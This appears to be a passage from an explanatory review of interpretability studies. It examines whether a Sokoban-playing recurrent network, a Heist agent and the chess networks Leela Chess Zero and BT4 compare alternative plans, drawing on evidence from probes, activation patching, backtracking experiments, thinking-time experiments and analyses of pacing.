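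Some of the network's choices remain unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues found that slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways that do not match which plan is best. They also could not label 21 channels, and they suspect that some of these add or subtract activation on difficult levels. These channels may therefore influence route choice in a way that nobody has yet described, which could in principle include something closer to an estimate of how good each route is.

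If the network estimates what a whole plan would earn, a failure from the 2024 study suggests that the estimate is unreliable when several boxes are involved. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. Each path may be fine by itself, but the two can't both succeed, so the combined plan should get a much lower estimate. The later work found that the network represents each box separately, without a unified picture of the board, which would help explain the mistake.

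### The case for calling the activations a value function

A Q function gives a value to each action in each state, working backward from the rewards much as dynamic programming does. With this network's discount, an action's value would be its immediate reward plus 0.97 times the value of the best next action.

The path channels resemble a value function in several respects. Each holds a number for a square and a direction, which is close to a state and an action. Targets start positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, and the same weights that extend a path carry both along it. Negative activation from a wall at the end of a route can therefore reach the fork where the route began. When two directions compete at a square, the one with the higher number wins. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore argue that the activations serve as a value function, since they gather information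 about a path and determine which path survives.

The numbers resemble a Q function less closely in their size and in how they arise. In a true Q function for the single-box level above, values fall steadily with distance from the target, from 10.9 for the last push to about 10.5 for the one before it and about 10.1 for the one before that. Taufeeque and colleagues concede that the path channels do not capture the length of a plan at all, even though every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The preference for short paths comes from the speed of the extension weights, which also introduce the built-in bias towards straight lines. A Q function passes value only from later actions to earlier ones, while the network also passes activation forward from the box, so the strength of a path at any square depends on activation from both directions.

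A simpler network shows that positive and negative signals can select a route without measuring how good it is. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a forerunner of the Sokoban research, a recurrent network that solves mazes in which only one path connects any two places. An intersection becomes negative if all the branches the network has already filled in are negative, and positive if one of them is positive. Once the dead ends are filled, the correct path remains. The signals indicate only whether a branch connects, and the maze has no competing routes to rank. The Sokoban network does more than this, because its signals are graded and its routes do compete. However, the selection of the 13-square route suggests that, beyond indicating that a route connects, the grades mostly reflect timing and shape.

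The output of the network's value head, which training requires, does track step penalties. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this output from the recurrent layers. A probe that reads the whole board accounts for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, while probes that read a single square account for 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked whether the single-square readings gave values for different plans and found no such pattern. They think the whole-board probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost completely determines the remaining reward. The value head probably works similarly, by counting active squares in the path channels.

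If so, the length of a route affects the value estimate only after the network has formed that route. The architecture is consistent with this, because the value head reads the final layer after the last tick and its output does not return to the recurrent layers, where the network settles on a route. The estimate can therefore reflect that a plan is long, but it cannot cause the network to choose a shorter one.

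Taufeeque and colleagues have become more cautious about the term. The June 2025 version of their paper has "a transition model and value function" in its subtitle, and its abstract compares the activations to a value function whose magnitudes determine which branch of a plan survives. That version already includes the 13-against-7 test and the admission about plan length. The later version, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes its title from the path channels and the weights that extend them. Its abstract begins with the same two findings, and the argument about Q functions appears in the discussion.

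The slides for that conference fall somewhere between the two. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search much as the 2024 study did, and they put the winner-takes-all mechanism under the heading "Value function (plan selection)". They conclude that they can identify the plans, the transition model and "sort of a value function". That hedge seems right, because the mechanism is well supported but it is unclear whether its numbers should be called values.

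### How the mechanism fares against the four conditions

On the level with two equal routes, the network meets the first condition, which is to have two candidate futures for the same decision. Each route is a course of action with a predicted result, since the marked squares show the box's path and the target where it would end. Both routes are present at once, and both persist when the researchers remove the inhibition. The network may never treat a route as a unit, because the competition is between directions at a square. But the directions at the box's square connect to different continuations, and when one direction wins, its continuation does too.

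The Sokoban network partly meets the condition that each score depends on the predicted result. A route gains activation when it connects to a target and loses it when it runs into a wall, so the score depends on where the route leads. This captures more of the result than PlanDiv's default score does, but still only a small part. The score leaves out the number of steps and, judging by the two boxes heading for one target, can miss that another box's route already leads to the same place.

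The scores must also share a scale on which higher means better, and the case for comparison is weakest on this requirement. The activations share a scale in the sense that activation for one direction lowers activation for another, but higher does not reliably mean better. The 13-square route had the higher activation but was worth about two points less, and the straight branch at the fork had the higher activation but led to a wall. These errors follow from how paths grow, which favors whichever route finishes early or runs straight. If they looked like noise around a route's true worth, there would be a stronger argument that the network compares futures using a poor estimate.

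Finally, changing a score must be able to change the choice. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box-movement channels, the agent took the intended alternative action 86.3% of the time, so these activations do control behavior. But the same activation represents both the plan and its score. Raising the activation for "right" at a square strengthens the rightward route, but it also writes "go right" into the plan. The path channels therefore offer no obvious way to change a route's predicted payoff without changing its moves. We would expect these edits to have a high success rate whether the network compares routes or just follows the strongest activations.

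On this evidence, the network represents alternative routes and selects among them, which single-plan refinement doesn't require. The selection uses a score of sorts, because a route that fails to connect to the target usually loses. Among routes that do connect, the score seems to depend on which was ready first and arrived strongest. This fits first-to-finish selection better than comparison, although the tie in the 13-against-7 test shows that finishing first isn't the only factor.

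A more direct test would use targets with different rewards, but none of these papers reports one. Such a test is difficult in the standard game because all targets look alike and give the same reward. When a single box has a single destination, two workable routes differ in reward mainly because of their length, which the path channels do not represent. Researchers would probably have to train a new network on a version with, for example, red targets worth 1 point and blue targets worth 3, then place a red target near a box and a blue one further away. If the network still extended its paths by one square per convolution, it would finish the red route first. To choose the blue target, it would need some way for a later route to override an earlier one because of its higher reward.

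The closest thing to such an experiment is in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which examines a different network trained on Heist, a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers then placed the agent in a maze without locks, where it could walk straight to any of the four objects, and it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Going straight to the gem would have been more efficient, so the agent was still following the order it had learned in training.

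Adding the same number to every activation in one layer could redirect the agent. With 4.8 added, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time, and with 5.8 subtracted it went to the red key 52% of the time. Activations in this layer are strongly negative at the start of a level and rise as the agent collects objects. The study's explanation is that raising them all imitates a later stage of the game, when a different key comes next. The choice of target would then depend on how far along the routine the agent appears to be. If the activations were simply scores for the candidate targets, adding the same number to all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

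The layer holds much more than scores, and according to the study, such large changes may not act through the same pathway as the agent's normal choices. The experiment also did not vary how much each object was worth. It does show that a trained agent can choose consistently among several reachable targets, and that researchers can switch its choice by editing its activations. It provides no evidence that the agent has weighed one target's payoff against another's.

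## How the Sokoban network abandons a failing route and uses extra time

The winner-takes-all mechanism can choose between two branches before either has reached anything, so the Sokoban network sometimes commits to a route that fails. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network can undo such a choice with the same weights it uses to draw paths. It also makes better plans when given more time before its first move. A planner that never compares two futures could have both abilities, even though they look like deliberation.

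### A path that runs into a wall

Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "plan extension kernels" for the weights that extend a path. Forward kernels extend it in the direction the box will travel, and backward kernels extend it from the target towards the box. Both also carry negative activation, so an obstacle at the end of a path can erase the squares already added to it.

They traced this process on the level where the straight branch of a fork beats the turn and then meets a wall. They call this 20-by-20 board the "backtrack level", and the path growing back from the target passes three decision points:

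1. At D1, the straight branch, in a box-down channel, suppresses the turn, in a box-right channel.
2. At D2, the path meets a wall. It turns and continues in a box-right channel until it meets another wall at D3.
3. The wall at D3 produces strong negative activation in that channel. Because the path grew in reverse, the forward kernels are the ones that carry the negative activation back towards D2.
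4. The box-down activation at D1 weakens. The turn that lost earlier now becomes active, and the path grows along it until it joins the piece growing forward from the box.

To check that the negative activation causes this retreat, the researchers made the activation on the wall squares near D3 positive without changing its size. The network then kept the failed path and drew it straight through the wall.

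Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on data from 512 levels. They looked for moments when a square in the plan lost more than half its activation in one step, after a neighboring square had shown negative activation. Making the neighbor's activation positive preserved the plan square's activation in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the gap to other functions of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding positions from which the level is unsolvable.

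A trial counted as a success if one square kept its activation, regardless of what the agent did next. The researchers also chose moments that already looked like backtracking, so the percentages don't show how often the network prunes its plans this way. Still, the result is good evidence that the network corrects its plan. If it refines a single plan, suppressing the fault signal should let a faulty plan survive, and the path through the wall did survive.

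The negative activation marks a limit to the path's growth, at the target as well as at the wall. The network uses negative contributions to stop a path from extending past its target, which is the best place for a path to end, so the negative activation is a poor measure of how bad a route is.

Backtracking also depends on a balance between drawing paths and erasing them. The network fails on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of the backtrack level because activation fades as a path gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the paths by 1.2, the network solved the 40-by-40 version, but at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack. If the network scored routes separately from drawing them, drawing a bad route more strongly wouldn't necessarily stop the network from abandoning it.

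### Whether the revived branch was a second candidate

The turn at D1 was available before the straight branch failed, and it took over when the straight branch weakened. The turn could therefore have been a rival candidate that was weaker at first and later prevailed. That depends on what its activation represented while the straight branch was still stronger.

A toy model of the fork, with invented numbers, makes this easier to see. Let the straight branch receive support of 0.8 and the turn 0.4, because the weights for straight lines are larger. Each activation also subtracts half of the other's:

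$$x_S = \max(0,\; 0.8 - n - 0.5\,x_T), \qquad x_T = \max(0,\; 0.4 - 0.5\,x_S).$$

Here $x_S$ and $x_T$ are the activations for the straight branch and the turn, and $n$ is the amount the wall at D3 subtracts from the straight branch. When $n$ is 0, the straight branch settles at 0.8 and the turn at 0. When $n$ is 0.3, they settle at 0.4 and 0.2. When $n$ reaches 0.6, the straight branch is at 0 and the turn is at 0.4.

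The turn becomes the stronger option once $n$ passes 0.4, although its support never changes. In a sense the network has compared two numbers, since the switch depends on which is larger. But the turn's 0.4 comes from the shape of the path and does not depend on where the turn leads. If the turn also led to a wall, the switch would happen at the same value of $n$, and the plan would then run into the second wall.

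When the network switches routes, it has followed one route to a dead end and has only the first step of another. Because the network hasn't predicted where that step leads, the step isn't a candidate future. It is more like the untried branch that a backtracking search returns to, so this episode counts as a repair.

One complication is that the network's memory already held part of the second route before the switch. This was the piece of path growing forward from the box, which became part of the solution. But it could also have joined the straight branch if that branch had been open, so it doesn't favor either route.

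The case for repair is weaker on a small open board, where two routes can both be nearly complete before one fails. The surviving route would then be a real second candidate. To distinguish repair from comparison, researchers could add a wall some distance beyond the turn at D1. The extra wall should delay or prevent the switch if the network tests both branches first, but the switch should happen at the same tick as before if the network only repairs the failed path.

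### Naive routes that give way to longer ones

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and used probes to show its plans switch from obvious routes to longer ones that work. In another example, the plan changes the left-most box's target. They also show the agent forming plans on boards where walls appear or disappear during play, which never happened in training.

Bush and colleagues interpret these changes of route and target as the agent forming a naive plan, evaluating it, and revising it because it is infeasible or could be improved. Rejecting an infeasible plan requires only a fault signal, like the one at D3, but replacing a workable plan with a better one would require some measure of quality. The examples don't show which of these the agent is doing. They describe this part of their evidence as qualitative, and don't count how often a decoded route changes or how often an obstacle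 explains the change.

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a paper from the same project as the 2024 probe study, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) tested the network on an almost empty board. They edited its activations during the first four steps to make the agent push a box along a roundabout route, and the agent did so. When the editing stopped, the network formed a shorter route from the box's new position and dropped the rest of the first one.

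Nothing had blocked the roundabout route, so fault detection doesn't explain why the network dropped it. The network might have compared the two routes by length. But a shorter path also takes less time to complete, and the artificial route may have faded once nobody was refreshing it. A more informative test would be to let the network form a long route by itself, then open a shortcut and see whether it switches.

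Bush and colleagues' edits show that the network can also abandon a sound route. They built 200 levels in which a box can reach its target by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "no box will leave this square" along the short route, and its vector for the desired direction at the box's first square on the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% when they used vectors from untrained probes. The equivalent edits to the agent's own path worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases.

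The first part of this edit is close to a false alarm, the other test for single-plan refinement. The researchers marked a good route as unusable, and the network filled in a different one. But they also wrote the first move of the replacement, so the network may have depended on that help. Repeating the edit with only the "no box" vectors would test whether it finds the long route without it.

Some routes disappear from the network's plan because the agent has completed them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network deletes each move after making it, because the weights that detect the agent and the boxes in their new positions counteract the old activation. A count of abandoned routes has to exclude these completed moves.

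### What the network gains from thinking first

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated Guez and colleagues' 2019 thinking-time experiment on their own trained network. Before letting the network move, they showed it the first image of a level several times so that its memory could update. On 50,000 medium-difficulty levels, the share it solved rose from 76.6% with no extra steps to a peak of 81.3% with six extra steps (18 extra ticks). The table shows what those six steps changed.

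| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the extra steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher reward with them | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower reward with them | 5.26% |
| Not solved either way | 16.50% |

The levels that the network solves only with extra time suggest that it is greedy when it has little time. In these levels, the agent places its first three boxes on targets later when given extra steps, and the fourth earlier. In one example, the agent without extra time immediately pushes a box one square to the right, and by the time it has dealt with another box, a third can no longer reach its target. With extra time, it starts with a different box and solves the level.

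Either a comparer or a refiner could produce this improvement, and the same applies to the 18.98% of levels where the agent earned more.

When given extra time, the network failed on about 3% of the levels it could already solve, or 2.23% of all levels. These losses are more informative than the gains. On one puzzle from outside the training set, the network succeeded with up to 16 extra steps and failed with 32 or more. A planner that keeps its best candidate until another scores higher shouldn't lose a working solution by thinking longer, as long as its scores are reliable, but a refiner that overwrites its only plan easily can. The losses are only mild evidence for refinement, because a comparer with unreliable scores could make the same mistake, and some of the changes may be chance if the agent draws its moves at random.

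Another clue is which levels need more thinking time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps many partial solutions and repeatedly extends the most promising one. They recorded the length of the best solution and the number of positions A* explored to find it. Levels where the network needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, but the number of positions explored was only weakly related to the thinking steps needed.

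If the network used its extra time mainly to compare alternatives, it would probably need more time on levels full of tempting dead ends, where A* explores many positions. A link between extra time and solution length fits better with a network that needs the time to draw a long plan. But a level can be easy for one search method and hard for another, and the researchers suspect that the network and A* use different heuristics. So the result is evidence against a search resembling A*, but it doesn't rule out other ways of comparing routes.

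### Pacing as a source of time

The network can also gain time by walking in circles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a cycle as a series of moves that returns the agent to where it started without touching a box. After merging overlapping cycles, they counted 13,702 on the medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm.

When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps disappeared. They also tested cycles at any point in a level by making the agent wait for $N$ steps when it was about to begin a cycle of $N$ steps. In 82.39% of cases, it did not start another cycle in the next $N$ steps.

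The second figure, 82.39%, measures how often the agent went on without starting a new cycle after waiting. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the share of cycles that disappeared when the network had time to think, but the waiting replaced the original cycle in every case.

The replacement experiment also tested whether walking in a circle has any effect that waiting doesn't. In at least 60% of levels, the agent that had waited made exactly the same moves as the agent that had walked for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution in the training set. So in most levels, the extra time seems to matter more than the movement.

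Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also used a probe to follow the plan during cycles on hard levels. They paired each step in a cycle with a non-cycle step at the same point in a random episode. The probe's F1 score, which measures how well the decoded plan matches the pushes the agent later makes, was 51.13 at the start of cycles and 68.13 at the paired steps. The plan then improved 60% faster during cycles, with F1 rising by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.37 outside them.

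The plan may improve faster during cycles because it starts out worse. Its average score is 51.13 at the start of cycles, which is 48.87 points short of perfect, and 68.13 outside them, which is 31.87 points short. The plan closes about 2.0% of this gap per step during cycles and 1.9% outside them. On these averages, the network could be computing in the same way all the time and pacing when its plan is poor. The low score at the start of cycles is therefore better evidence for the purpose of pacing than the speed of improvement is.

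The standard agent has to move at every step, so it can only gain time by walking. In another experiment, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents that could also wait, with a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points for waiting and the usual 0.1 for each move. As the penalty for waiting fell, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, but the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is what we would expect if the agent needs a certain amount of time and takes it in whichever way has the smaller penalty, although a few cycles remained that may have been accidental.

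The rewards can explain why training would produce pacing. During the second billion steps of training, the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved rose from 70.4% to 76.6%, and its average reward rose from 3.40 to 4.52, or about 18 reward points for each additional level solved. At that rate, the net gain of 4.64 percentage points from six thinking steps adds about 0.84 reward points per level, more than the 0.6 the agent would lose by walking for those six steps. The network already solves 99.3% of the ordinary test levels, so solving the rest would add at most about 0.13 reward points per level. This rough estimate ignores any moves saved later, but it suggests that pacing increases reward only when the agent reserves it for difficult levels.

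Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network learns when it needs to pace. They found that the benefit of extra thinking time on medium-difficulty levels slowly declines late in training, perhaps because the network needs less time on these levels and already paces when it needs more. Pacing only when necessary might seem to require a kind of internal evaluator that judges whether the plan is ready.

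A probe trained to detect whether the agent is in a cycle had an F1 score of 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. The researchers take this weak result to mean that the network doesn't represent whether it is pacing. The agent may drift when no path is active enough to determine its direction, and stop once a path is complete. Pacing would then follow directly from an unfinished plan, and training could favor it without the network estimating the value of more thought.

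Pacing is good evidence that the network benefits from computing before it commits, and that training encouraged this. It doesn't show whether the network uses that time to compare routes or to repair a single one.

### Routes that a probe cannot show

Bush and colleagues' probes, like those in the 2024 study, were trained on the moves the agent finally made, so they are poorly suited to finding routes that the network represented and then dropped. Their probe for pushes also outputs only one of five labels per square: up, down, left, right or never. Suppose it scores "down" at 2.1 and "right" at 2.0 on the box's square. The decoded plan will show only a down arrow. If "right" scores higher at the next tick, the arrow will turn right, and competition between two routes will look like revision of a single route. Publishing all five scores for each square would help distinguish the two.

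Averages across episodes hide how the network reaches its final choice. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes at each of the 15 extra ticks. The average F1 score rose over these ticks, which they took as evidence that the agent refines its plan through iterative search. But the score measures agreement with the agent's later moves, so it improves whenever the network gets closer to a final choice, whatever process it uses.

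The average score can rise smoothly even when individual plans improve in jumps. For example, a network might hold two routes and switch from one to the other at a single tick, raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9. If the switch is equally likely at each of the 15 ticks, the average over many episodes will rise in a straight line by about 0.027 per tick. A network that repairs one square at a time could produce the same line. Curves for single episodes would show whether the score climbs gradually or jumps, though a jump could still come from first-to-finish selection.

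Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. In general, the better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five thinking steps. This links the benefit of extra time to the plans that the probes decode. But the agent went on to carry out all of these plans, so the correlation provides no evidence about rejected plans.

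Reading the path channels directly avoids some of these problems, because two directions can be active at once. Taufeeque and colleagues still checked their labels against later moves, by predicting each channel's activation from the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation was 66.4% for the box-movement channels and 50.8% for the agent-movement channels. They consider these figures lower bounds, partly because the agent's moves can't account for activation that represents a rejected plan.

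The unexplained activation might therefore include routes that the network considered and dropped, along with gradual changes in strength that a simple fit would miss. To look for such routes, researchers could block the agent's preferred route and record which one it takes instead. They could then train a probe to predict that second route from the network's activations on the unblocked board. If this probe outperformed one trained only on the board, the network would probably be representing an alternative that it never uses. Researchers would still need to test whether the alternative has a score, and whether raising that score makes the agent take it.

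### Planning with less recurrence

The full network can revise a plan over several ticks and carry it from one move to the next. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also studied two simpler networks to see how much of its planning depends on these abilities. The first, DRC(1,1), has a single recurrent layer that runs once per move. Extra thinking time makes its plans more accurate too, and removes more than 60% of its early cycles. But the levels it newly solves don't have longer solutions as thinking time increases, which suggests that its planning capacity is limited even with more time.

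The second is a ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with no memory of earlier moves. It has more than twice as many weights as the full DRC but solves only 59.4% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%. A probe applied to all its layers together still predicts future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the DRC's 86.4, so the ResNet represents long plans without recurrence.

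The ResNet's plans improve from layer to layer. Probes applied to one layer at a time become more accurate through the early and middle layers, with scores of up to 63.9. The plans don't improve over successive moves, because the network has to work each one out again from the current board. If it ever abandons a failing route before moving, it has to do so between layers, within a single pass.

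## Whether a chess network weighs several lines of play

Leela Chess Zero's network is a good place to look for a comparison of futures, if training ever produces one. Chess gives it more to compare than Sokoban would, because a player usually has several sensible moves, and the lines that follow them can end in anything from checkmate to the loss of a queen. The network also learned from the results of tree searches, which compare lines explicitly. Like the ResNet, it has to finish any planning in a single pass through its layers.

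### Looking ahead along one line

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the first player's second move. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a much weaker network doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

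The researchers measured how patching changed the log odds of the correct first move, which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a move with probability $p$. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55. Leela's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on the square where a piece will land two moves later.

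The researchers also examined Leela's attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow how pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, the researchers stopped the heads for the type of piece making the third move from passing on information from the square where it landed. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer convey what it would attack from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, so Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the third move would achieve.

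Finally, a simple probe predicted the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but the choice of puzzles limits what they can show. Because the researchers needed a known line to look for, they used puzzles with a single winning move at every turn and kept only those where Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%. Such positions have the fewest plausible alternatives to compare, and the experiments would have missed any second line that Leela represented and rejected. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether Leela compares lines, a process they say one might call search.

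### What it could mean to consider several moves

Leela's policy head always ranks alternatives. It gives every legal move a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The scores share a scale and determine the choice, so the design alone largely meets two of the four conditions for comparison. The open questions are whether the network represents a future for each move it scores and whether the score depends on how that future turns out.

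Evidence that Leela considers several moves therefore has three possible readings:

- **Move scoring:** Leela scores the moves in parallel from features of the present board, with no future attached to any of them.
- **Look-ahead without outcome scores:** Leela represents several lines, but something other than their outcomes settles the choice, such as a general preference for quiet moves.
- **Outcome comparison:** Leela represents several lines, and each first move's score depends on how good the end of its line would be.

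If Leela chooses moves by comparing predicted outcomes, its preference for the knight sacrifice should weaken when the predicted ending gets worse but the predicted moves stay the same. Only the outcome-comparison explanation implies this.

### Puzzles with two promising lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the same network, Leela, only on puzzle positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela also gave at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up, so each first move led to a clear line of play. One of the two lines was the puzzle's solution.

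Several further requirements helped separate the effects of the two lines. The first and third moves of lines A and B had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded solutions that end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process those differently. The altered positions used for patching also had to keep both first moves legal but make them much less attractive. Out of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 remained.

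Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised Leela's odds of choosing A, while patching that of A's first move consistently lowered them. Patching the landing square of B's third move also often raised the odds of choosing A. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines and the later consequences of each.

Part of this effect follows from the softmax. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's weight and changes nothing else, A's probability rises to $0.45/(0.45+0.225+0.10)$, or about 58%. The result therefore doesn't show that the two lines interact inside the network. The raw score for each move would show whether patching B's future lowers B's score, raises A's or does both.

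Even so, the third-move result is evidence against pure move scoring. It suggests that the score for B's first move uses information from the square where B's line continues. This is open to doubt because that square also matters in the present position. If B's third move captures a rook, the patched activations may encode that an unprotected rook stands there. Leela could have learned that a certain first move tends to be good when such a rook is on the board, without representing the capture as a later move.

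The behavior of L12H12 makes this alternative less likely. This head responds to a pattern in which the opponent recaptures on the first move's landing square and the third move lands elsewhere. When both lines have this pattern, the head carries information back from the third move to the first in each line separately. Cruz found no significant exchange between the lines. The network therefore seems to run the same look-ahead mechanism on two lines side by side.

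An exception appeared in positions that Cruz composed by hand, where two different first moves each lead to checkmate. There, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. But Leela could connect the lines without evaluating them, and in one of these positions it chose neither checkmate.

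The samples are also small. The published patching results cover four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities, so many positions were less balanced than intended.

On the whole, Cruz's experiment supports the view that Leela can represent more than one line. It can't establish that Leela compares the lines' outcomes, because Cruz did not vary how good one line's ending was while keeping its moves the same. The patches replaced whatever information the network held at a square, which may have included the predicted outcome, the planned move and facts about the present board.

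Cruz also reports that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead, to the player's own fourth move. The evidence is much weaker than for the third move. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and the probe predicted that square only slightly better than a probe on a randomly initialized network. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, and accepts that the results don't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Even if Leela does look that far ahead, it could be following one line without comparing it with another.

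### What "parallel reasoning" means

Patching a whole square replaces all the information in its activations at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate that information. They studied BT4, a newer and larger version of Leela, and trained a sparse replacement layer as a simplified stand-in for each of its components. These replacements describe a component's output as a sum of features. Each feature is active on few squares and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing knight stands here". Every layer of the network has 16,384 features for attention and another 16,384 for the feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Only 30 of each kind can be active on a square.

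The replacement layers are approximate, so they miss some of the computation. Their error is below 30% of the size of the original output, and they account for more than 60% of its variation. For any candidate move, the researchers then look for the features whose removal most changes the move's probability, and link the ones that affect each other into what they call a reasoning pathway.

The paper's main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but in this position it splits its probability among three moves.

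| Change to the position or network | Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| White's g2 pawn taken off the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Feature for a pawn on g2 removed | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

The pathway for the checkmate includes features that carry the support of White's bishop from d3 to h7. Strongly suppressing them lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another feature marks the squares that a black rook defends along its row. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. The move's probability thus depends on the bishop supporting h7 and the rook not defending it.

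The g2 pawn's influence is surprising because the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. The researchers' explanation is that the pawn makes White's king look safe, which makes the network more likely to miss an immediate win. The raw scores fit this explanation. Removing the pawn raised the checkmate's score by 1.55 but lowered the scores of the other two captures by 4.55 and 3.37, so most of the change came from those two captures. Their scores may have fallen because they no longer dealt with a threat to White's king.

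This case fits move scoring at least as well as a comparison of what each move would lead to. The line is only one move long, and the features that make it work, including the bishop's diagonal and the squares the rook covers, are all visible on the present board. A network that scores moves from such features would respond to these edits in the same way.

Lin and colleagues use three measures to test whether BT4 handles candidate moves in parallel. One is path overlap, which takes the 100 most influential features in each of two moves' pathways and divides the number they share by the number of distinct features across both. For the top two moves in random positions, overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% when the network clearly favored one move, 8.39% when it favored two about equally, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Two random sets of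 features would have an overlap of 0.17%.

The other two metrics measure causal effects. Path cohesion is the average change in a pathway's later features when the researchers remove an earlier feature of the same pathway. Path coupling is the average change when the removed feature belongs to the other move's pathway. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%.

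"Parallel reasoning" therefore means that the network computes its support for different moves through mostly separate features that have little effect on one another. We would expect this from the design of the policy head, which computes a move's score from only the squares where the piece starts and lands. Lin and colleagues make the same connection, and found that the important features in deeper layers are concentrated on those two squares.

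None of the three measures detects whether a pathway contains later moves. Two moves could have separate pathways because the network follows a line of play for each, or because it scores each from different facts about the board. The researchers mention another position where a pathway recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, but the measures count pathways with and without look-ahead alike.

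Low coupling doesn't count against comparison either, since the robot controller GPC-RANK clearly compares futures and also scores each one separately. Low coupling does suggest that moves don't compete strongly inside BT4's layers, unlike in the Sokoban network, where one direction suppresses another. First-to-finish selection is also unlikely to explain Leela's choice, because the policy head produces all the move scores together after the last layer.

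### When look-ahead finds the move and Leela plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which Leela ranks the correct move first at an intermediate layer but then plays a different move. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and used the logit lens, a technique that reads a provisional set of move probabilities from each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remains to the policy head. If Leela chose moves by the outcomes of the lines it represents, finding a winning line should usually be enough for it to play the winning move.

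They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, along with 23,601 that Leela solves. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as it had for Jenner and colleagues. Leela therefore represents the winning continuation, and this supports the correct move, but not strongly enough for Leela to play it.

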